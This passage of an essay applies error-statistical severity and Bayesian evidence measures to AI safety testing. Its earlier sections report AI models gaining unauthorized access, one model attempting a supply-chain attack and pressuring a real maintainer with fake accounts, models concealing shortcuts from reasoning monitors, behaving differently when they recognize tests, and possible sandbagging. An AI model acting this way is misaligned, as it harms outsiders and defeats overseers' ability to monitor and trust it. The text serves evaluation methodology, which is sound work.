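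The weak point of all these studies is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Investigators who know that someone has planted a flaw will search harder than those who expect to find nothing. Planting may also leave traces. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, and found that behaviors taught through invented documents were easier to uncover than those taught through examples. If the planting method makes that much difference, a natural flaw could be easier or harder to find than either. A cautious auditor would plant faults in several ways and use the lowest hit rate.

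Known real failures are a useful supplement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three of them. It missed the fourth because nobody had realized that a further set of transcripts came from tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

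The second search found all four known incidents, which supports a sensitivity above 0.47 if those four are typical of serious incidents. They probably aren't entirely typical, since the search's designers knew about all four. The second search is still much better evidence than the first, which could not have found anything in the transcripts it left out.

### When a monitor relies on what the model writes

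Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors that read it. The sensitivity of such a monitor depends on whether the model mentions what it is doing. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20% of its tasks and mentions nine out of ten of them in its reasoning. The developer then trains it with a penalty for any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Afterwards the model takes shortcuts in 16% of tasks but mentions only half of them. A monitor that catches only the mentioned shortcuts would find them in 18% of tasks before the training and 8% after.

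The monitor records failures at a rate of p × s, so a fall in the count can mean the model takes fewer shortcuts or mentions fewer of them. In this example, s fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Anyone who treated s as fixed would think training had removed more than half of the shortcuts, when it had removed only a fifth.

Sensitivity can also change from one model to the next without any such penalty. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Testers who measured a hit rate on last year's model therefore need to measure it again on the current one.

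### When a model recognizes the test

A test can also miss a tendency to fail because the failure does not occur during the test. If a model behaves better when it recognizes that someone is testing it, its record will look better than its behavior in use. Suppose this prevents a share a of the failures that would occur in the same situations in real use. The severity of a clean test, for a claim about real use, is then

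1 − (1 − p1 × (1 − a) × s)^n.

With 300 clean trials and perfect detection, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% has a severity of 0.95 if a is 0, 0.26 if a is 0.9 and zero if a is 1. Better graders cannot help, because they can't record failures that don't occur in the test. Planting faults in the results doesn't help either, since this checks whether the test records a failure, not whether it gives the model a realistic occasion to fail.

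Testers seldom know a. They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. But a model may recognize a test and behave as usual, or recognize it without writing that it has. Recognition can also make the results look more alarming than they should, if the model does something harmful because it believes that no real people are involved.

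A test can also miss a failure if a model misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage, but warned that its method might not catch sophisticated models that behave this way. The tests could support the claim that these models rarely sabotage research in scenarios like those tested, but could hardly support the same claim about scenarios where success looks certain.

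### The AI Security Institute's replay study

An incident in July 2026 gave AISI a rare chance to compare tests with real behavior. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack (hiding malicious code in software that others rely on). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

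In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published AISI's study of why this happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary the model had been using as its memory of the task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet.

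With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With an additional section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

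Järviniemi and colleagues do not calculate severity, but the three attacks in 25 runs give the claim "it ignores this instruction more than 3% of the time" a severity of 0.96 for this replayed situation. The models' answers also differed from their actions. Models that went on to attack would have passed a safety test that consisted of asking them whether an attack would be harmful, so the test's sensitivity to this failure would have been close to zero.

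A monitor that looked for concern about harm in the model's reasoning might do little better. Models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor that flagged only those runs would have missed 43% to 89% of the attacks.

The second part of the study measured how often eight models attempted such an attack in 100 new simulated scenarios. Each model received a security challenge and a record of failed attempts to solve it.

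| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
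| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If the result counts as 60 out of 100 independent trials, the claim that Mythos 5 would attempt an attack in more than half of scenarios like these passes with a severity of 0.97. Test recognition hardly affects this claim, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, and it attacked anyway.

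Opus 5.5's clean record is harder to interpret. One hundred clean scenarios give the claim that its attack rate is below 3% a severity of 0.95 for the simulated scenarios themselves. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. If that suspicion had prevented nine out of ten attacks, the claim would have a severity of only 0.26 for situations that Opus 5.5 does not take for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment instead of greater awareness of being tested.

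GPT-5.5 has the same clean record, but it mostly gave up because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an account. So the scenarios barely tested whether it would attack if attacking were easy. Counting only attempts would make GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe.

The results for GPT-6 Astra could be off in either direction, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of a failure, even if the model states that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" when they were real.

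### A judgement without a number: METR's review of Anthropic

Some safety claims can't be tested by running 3,000 trials and counting the failures. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (a model pursuing something other than what its developers intend). We can still apply S-2 in words by asking whether Anthropic's evidence would very probably have looked worse if the risk were higher.

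In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, came close to answering this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

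A claim can be probable without having been well tested, as with the engineer's new pump, so it is consistent to agree with a conclusion and reject the methods behind it. METR's best guess is about the probability that the risk is low, while its doubts are about how well Anthropic tested that claim. The reviewers do not use Mayo's terms. Applying them means assessing the parts of Anthropic's argument separately, because not all of them were tested equally well.

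The best-tested claim is that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. Users and testers push models to do as much as they can, so someone would probably have seen greater abilities. This test is moderately severe at most, because a model might hide an ability. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

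Anthropic's assessments poorly tested the claim that the models have no serious hidden misalignment. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances, or only when it did not suspect a test, could have produced much the same results as a well-aligned one. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the assessments' limitations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

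Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR's reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The claim that monitoring would catch a dangerous model is therefore not just untested, because there is some evidence against it.

So the claim that "the risk was low" did not pass a severe test, although it may well be true. The part that did best in testing depends on limits to what models can do, and those limits may not last. Anyone who cites METR's agreement in support of a more capable model would need new evidence for the claims that were poorly tested this time.

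METR's review was a limited test. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic had left out something important, the reviewers would probably have reached the same best guess. Anthropic could also veto publication, which could create a selection effect if companies allowed only favorable reviews to appear. The veto is a reason to put slightly less weight on METR's agreement, but not to discount its criticisms, which Anthropic could have blocked. METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change.

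### A stricter review of a narrower claim

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model makes a claim that should be easier to test. It argues that the model is *unable* to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), not that the model is well aligned. DeepMind says that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on a set of tasks indicate that it lacks the necessary abilities.

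Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether that evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words, such as "moderate" or "weak", because they found that the probabilities needed for a calculation would be highly subjective.

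They judged that the evidence moderately supports the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supports the claim that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. They judged the evidence on situational awareness the same way.

They ask how well each of two hypotheses predicts the actual evidence, whereas Mayo's severity also depends on results that did not occur. Both approaches lead to the same conclusions here. If the model had top human-level stealth that these tasks could bring out, it would probably have done better on them, so the narrow claim passes fairly well. If it had abilities that appear only with better tools, more context or a reason to use them, its results might have been the same, so the broader claim was poorly tested.

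The reviewers also dispute the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved concealment. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. These incidents show that one change through a trusted channel can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight, although they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, since both were accidents. No number of stealth tests would have revealed that the argument overlooks harm done without stealth.

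This review bears on how much weight METR's best guess deserves. METR thought the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, and Barrett and colleagues found that claims of this kind are weakly supported outside the tests. The models, tests and developers differ, so the review's verdict does not transfer directly to METR's claim. But a claim that a model lacks an ability is well tested only to the extent that evaluators were likely to notice the ability if the model had it but did not display it.

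Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind offers no proof that its model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Severity requires less than proof. A developer could train several versions of a model to underperform, mix them with ordinary versions, and measure how often evaluators who don't know which is which identify them. If the evaluators caught all 20 of 20 such versions and raised few false alarms, a later finding of "no sandbagging" would be some evidence against sandbagging, at least of the kinds the developer had planted.

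## The objection that error probabilities are not evidence

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked only how well rival hypotheses predicted the evidence they had. Many statisticians think nobody should ask anything more. Severity also depends on results that could have occurred but did not, and these statisticians think such results are irrelevant to what the data show. If they are right, error probabilities can help someone plan a test but do not measure evidence.

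### The likelihood principle

Suppose again that an agent fails for the first time on task 100. If the tester planned to run 100 tasks, the probability of exactly one failure is 100 × p × (1 − p)^99. If the tester planned to stop at the first failure, the probability that it comes on task 100 is p × (1 − p)^99. With the data held fixed, each expression is a function of p, which statisticians call the likelihood of p.

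The two likelihoods differ by a factor of 100 whatever p is, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two rates is the same under both plans. For example, a rate of 1% makes the result about 4.1 times as likely as a rate of 0.1% does. The likelihood principle holds that, once the data are in, all their evidence about p lies in such ratios, so the two plans must give the same evidence. Severity violates this principle because the claim "below 5%" passes with severity 0.963 under the plan to run 100 tasks and 0.994 under the plan to stop at the first failure.

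This objection is serious because the agent did the same things in both cases, and the only difference is the tester's intention. A Bayesian who starts with the same prior under both plans will also end with the same probabilities, because the factor of 100 cancels out of Bayes' theorem.

### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two other principles that most of its opponents accept. According to the sufficiency principle, two results are the same evidence if they share a summary that keeps everything relevant to the unknown rate. According to the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been run without the toss.

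The argument is short. Suppose a coin toss decides between the two test plans.

1. By conditionality, if the coin selects the 100-task plan and one task fails, the evidence is the same as from that plan alone.
2. By conditionality again, if the coin selects the other plan and the first failure comes on task 100, the evidence is the same as from that plan alone.
3. Suppose someone hears only that one of these two results occurred. The chance that it came from the 100-task plan is 100/101, whatever the failure rate. Finding out which plan it was would therefore reveal nothing about the rate, so by sufficiency the two results are the same evidence.
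4. It follows that the two plans give the same evidence even when nobody tosses a coin.

Mayo disputes this in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). On her reading, conditionality requires a statistician who knows which experiment took place to use that experiment's error probabilities and ignore the coin. Step 3 takes the coin into account, so it conflicts with the first two steps.

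Dawid (2014), in a *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, replied that she was attacking a straw man, because Birnbaum's principle states that two pieces of evidence are equivalent, not which to use. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, also defend the proof, and find that Mayo's definition of sufficiency differs from the usual one in a way that blocks the proof. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, is closer to Mayo. He argues that Birnbaum left out a key hypothesis, and that with it the result depends on a known flaw in conditionality and is "almost vacuous". In his *Discussion* (2014), Evans accepts Mayo's reasoning but does not think it disposes of the theorem completely.

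The mathematics is now settled for experiments with finitely many possible results and finitely many candidate values of the unknown quantity. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They show that two results have proportional likelihoods exactly when a chain of at most four conditionality steps connects them. Conditionality therefore implies the likelihood principle without sufficiency, provided that each step asserts *equality* of evidence. They leave open whether it should. Some frequentists think that dropping the coin toss improves the evidence, in which case a chain of such steps would not show that the results at its two ends are equal as evidence.

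So the theorem does not force an error statistician to accept the likelihood principle, but rejecting the principle commits Mayo to treating the two results in step 3 as different evidence about the failure rate, even though learning which one occurred would reveal nothing about that rate. Her reason is that the plans had different chances of exposing a bad agent. Someone who doesn't already think those chances matter after the test need not accept that reason.

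Accepting the principle also causes a problem, because it makes a critic's decision to keep testing until the results look bad irrelevant to the evidence. Naming two rates in advance gives some protection. When the true rate is 0.1%, the probability that the data will *ever* favor 0.2% by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. But Mayo points out that such a bound covers only two hypotheses fixed beforehand, one of them true. If the critic can pick whichever rival rate fits best, enough testing will eventually produce any ratio. She reports that Birnbaum himself, along with Hacking and the statistician George Barnard, had abandoned the pure likelihood view by about 1972, mainly because it could not control such errors.

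### A severe test of an improbable claim

The philosopher Colin Howson made the base-rate objection in 1997, arguing that a claim can pass as severe a test as one likes and still be almost certainly false. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 with the disease test positive, but so do 4,995 of those without it, so fewer than 2% of the people who test positive have the disease. Yet when someone tests positive, the claim "this person has the disease" seems to have passed a severe test, because 95% of healthy people would have tested negative.

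Failure rates can show the same pattern. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, all advertised as failing in at most 0.1% of tasks. Ten of them fail in 0.02% of tasks and the other 990 fail in 0.11%. A buyer picks one at random and runs 2,995 tasks without a failure, which gives "at most 0.1%" a severity of 0.95. If every agent took this test, about five of the ten and 37 of the 990 would pass. The chance that the buyer's agent meets the advertised rate is therefore only about 13%.

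Mayo replies that Howson has applied the method where it doesn't belong. A significance test is for testing claims about an unknown feature of the process that produced the data. Whether a randomly chosen person is sick is the outcome of a random draw with known frequencies, so an error statistician can use Bayes' theorem. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, adds that the screening examples lack the basic features of a frequentist test, such as proper hypotheses and sampling distributions. Dethier agrees with Mayo and shows that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all made a similar distinction. The buyer who knows the makeup of the market should use that information, which is consistent with error statistics.

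The philosopher Peter Achinstein strengthened the objection. He argued that even if nobody has committed a fallacy, people want a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and passing a severe test does not provide one unless the hypothesis is also highly probable. Mayo answers that scientists want to know how well a claim has been tested.

Dethier supports her with a lottery example. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99% sure of losing, but would be just as sure if the ticket were the winner. Many philosophers deny that this person *knows* the ticket will lose, because the belief does not depend on the truth. Error probabilities measure that dependence, so they measure something people have reason to want. The engineer who trusts a new pump because of earlier models is in a similar position, and would trust it just as much if it were the exception.

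Mayo also reverses the example. Suppose only one in 1,000 residents of a poor town is ready for college, and a student from there passes a readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. Anyone who takes the town's figure as the student's prior probability of being ready will conclude that he is almost certainly not ready despite passing, so there was hardly any point in testing him. Dethier finds this troubling but not decisive, since a Bayesian does not have to use the town's figure. More evidence can also overcome a low prior. If the errors were independent, three passes in a row would raise the probability that he is ready from 0.1% to 87%.

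Mayo's reply defeats the charge of fallacy, but it does not address the buyer's practical problem. The severity of 0.95 describes how the test performs on agents that *break* the promise, while the 13% is the share of *passing* agents that keep it. Both figures can be correct, but neither can replace the other. As Haig explains in *Many perspectives*, error statisticians use probability to measure how well methods detect error, while orthodox Bayesians use it to measure belief or confirmation.

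### Bayes factors

People who want to measure evidence without first deciding how probable the hypotheses are often use a Bayes factor. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another:

BF10 = Pr(data | H1) / Pr(data | H0).

The odds of H1 against H0 after the test equal the odds before it times the Bayes factor. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, a factor of 3 to 10 is moderate evidence for H1, 10 to 30 is strong, and anything over 100 is extreme. Factors below 1 favor H0 in the same way.

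If both hypotheses specify a single rate, the Bayes factor is the ratio of their likelihoods. If H1 covers a range of rates, the analyst has to decide how probable each rate is under H1 and use those probabilities to average the likelihoods. This choice can change which hypothesis the Bayes factor favors. The next table compares a rate of exactly 0.1% with three alternatives after four failures in 1,000 trials.

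| Alternative to a rate of 0.1% | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4% | 13 to 1 for the alternative |
| Any rate from 0.1% to 1%, all equally probable | 7 to 1 for the alternative |
| Any rate from 0.1% to 100%, all equally probable | 15 to 1 for 0.1% |

The last alternative does badly because most rates in its range would almost never produce as few as four failures. The claim "above 0.1%" has a severity of 0.98 whichever alternative is used. Statisticians call this kind of clash the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and Mayo uses it to argue that Bayes factors can make a precise hypothesis too hard to refute.

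A Bayesian can fairly reply that nobody should think a working agent is as likely to fail in 90% of tasks as in 0.2%. Van Dongen and colleagues think it is good that researchers must consider such expectations beforehand. But a manufacturer and a critic who chose different alternative hypotheses could reach opposite conclusions from the same four failures, so a Bayes factor means little unless the report also states the alternative.

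### A Bayesian version of severity

Van Dongen and colleagues accept that severity matters, but they think it belongs in choosing the hypotheses and designing the experiment. On their account, a severe test compares hypotheses whose predictions are specific and differ sharply, so the researcher can expect a Bayes factor far from 1.

They illustrate this with two invented treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of the first treatment anywhere below 50% and that of the second anywhere above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts the rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows every combination of rates. If a quarter of patients recover on the first treatment and three-quarters on the second, the specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.4 from four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets 3.9 from twenty per treatment.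 A specific hypothesis also loses support faster when it is wrong.

They recommend controlling errors by calculating in advance how often a design would produce misleading evidence. In one example, researchers look for a moderate difference between two groups of 36 people and treat a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3 as evidence. If the difference is real, they will find evidence against it 9.6% of the time and reach no conclusion 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, the chance of misleading evidence falls to 0.2%.

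Van Dongen and colleagues then restate Mayo's principle in Bayesian terms. On their version, there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor in its favor exceeds some threshold and the probability of misleading evidence for it would be low if the competing claim were true.

Mayo replied in 2025 that this view is incompatible with the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the Bayes factor contains all the evidence once the data are in, so (b) cannot be a condition for having evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues themselves write that the Bayesian assessment after the experiment is the same whether or not the test was severe. Mayo considers two ways they could avoid the conflict. They could use error probabilities only in planning, as the statistician Richard Royall did, or take severity to mean only that a design can be expected to produce high Bayes factors. Either way,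 (b) would no longer affect what the finished test shows. She also objects that (b) covers only the named competitor, not every way the claim could be false.

Her argument succeeds against the "if and only if". Two experiments could produce the same Bayes factor even if one design seldom misleads and the other often does. Only the first would give evidence under the restated principle, but both would under the likelihood principle. Van Dongen and colleagues could drop (b) as a condition on evidence and keep it as advice about which experiments to run. That would be consistent and useful, but it would not help a reader judge a finished test.

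Mayo goes too far if she means that selection never affects a Bayes factor. Suppose a company reports only that the best of its five 100-task runs had no failures. A careful Bayesian would calculate the probability of *that* report. The Bayes factor for a failure rate of 0.1% against 1% is then 1.1, compared with 2.5 for a single planned run with no failures, so most of the evidence disappears, as it does when one corrects the severity for selection. If the company hides the other four runs, both methods fail. The real disagreement is about stopping rules and hypotheses chosen after seeing the data.

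In the review *Error and Inference*, the Bayesian statistician Robert (2011) asks why a Bayes factor would not satisfy condition S-2 as well as a p-value does. A Bayes factor can satisfy it if the tester calculates how often the factor would have been less favorable to the claim if the claim were false. In a fixed-length test that compares two rates, this frequency equals the ordinary severity at the rival rate, because more failures always shift the factor towards the higher rate. But the calculation uses results that did not occur, which the likelihood principle rules out.

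### The two approaches on the same 520 trials

Kaur's paper on red-team evaluations makes a direct comparison possible. It compares two harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, after a test of 520 prompts, dividing the probability of the result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one. With no harmful output, the ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

One harmful output is twice as probable on any given prompt at the higher rate, so the ratio becomes

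2 × (0.999/0.9995)^519 = 1.54.

| | No harm in 520 | One harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Probability of 0.1%, if the two rates were equally probable before | 44% | 61% |
| Severity of "below 0.1%" | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Severity of "above 0.05%" | 0 | 0.77 |

The two figures of 0.77 measure different things and match only because one rate is double the other. Both approaches imply that neither result settles much. Someone undecided between the two rates should remain nearly undecided, and no claim in the table has a severity near 0.95.

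Here a single harm is stronger evidence than a clean test. Kaur shows that this reverses at higher rates. For any rate and half that rate, the two results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about

ln 2 / n,

where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts this crossing rate is 0.133%. Above it, the clean test is the stronger evidence, because its absence of harm is more surprising. Below it, a clean test is what both rates predict, and the single harm is stronger. With 100,000 prompts, the crossing rate falls to about 0.0007%.

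| Rates compared | No harm in 520 | One harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the first row, the single harmful output favors the safer hypothesis. A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. One is fewer than expected at either rate, but it fits the lower rate better. This happens whenever the higher rate is more than twice the crossing rate, which here means above 0.27%. A clean test would still have been better news, because it would have favored the lower rate twice as strongly.

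The severity results are consistent with this reversal. After one harm, "below 1%" passes with severity 0.97, but "below 0.5%" passes with only 0.73. The ratio of 6.8 to 1 strongly favors 0.5% over 1%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is 0.5% or lower. A rate of 0.1%, which the comparison leaves out, makes a single harm more probable than either of those rates does.

The approaches disagree about whether the stopping rule matters. Suppose the one harm came on the last prompt, and the tester had planned to stop at the first harm. The likelihood ratios stay the same, but the severity of "below 1%" rises from 0.97 to 0.995. Few decisions would depend on so small a difference, though testing until the result looks right can change the severity much more.

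### What a decision needs besides severity

Neither a severity nor a likelihood ratio determines whether to release a model. That also depends on how probable the hypotheses were before the test and on the cost of each mistake. Kaur combines them in a simple rule. Let O be the odds of the higher rate against the lower one before the test, and let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if the likelihood ratio is at most

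1 / (L × O).

Suppose a regulator thinks the two rates equally probable and an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay. Release is then justified only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the regulator had good reason to think the lower rate nine times as probable initially, 4,813 would be enough for the second pair. A clean test of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77 for that pair, which is far too weak under either prior.

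A decision-maker can avoid stating a prior by adopting a fixed rule, such as requiring a severity of 0.95 for "at most 0.1%". This limits how often an agent that breaks the promise passes, however many agents in the market keep it. Such a rule is useful when the only person offering a prior is the one selling the agent, but it does not limit the share of approved agents that break the promise. In the market where only 10 of 1,000 agents keep the promise, about 87% of those that pass will break it. If 900 of the 1,000 kept it, with the same two failure rates, the figure would be under 1%.

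A regulator who approves many agents therefore has to find out which market it is in. It could monitor a random sample of the agents after approving them and count how many break the promise. If most do, the regulator should demand longer tests, even though every approved agent passed with a severity of 0.95.
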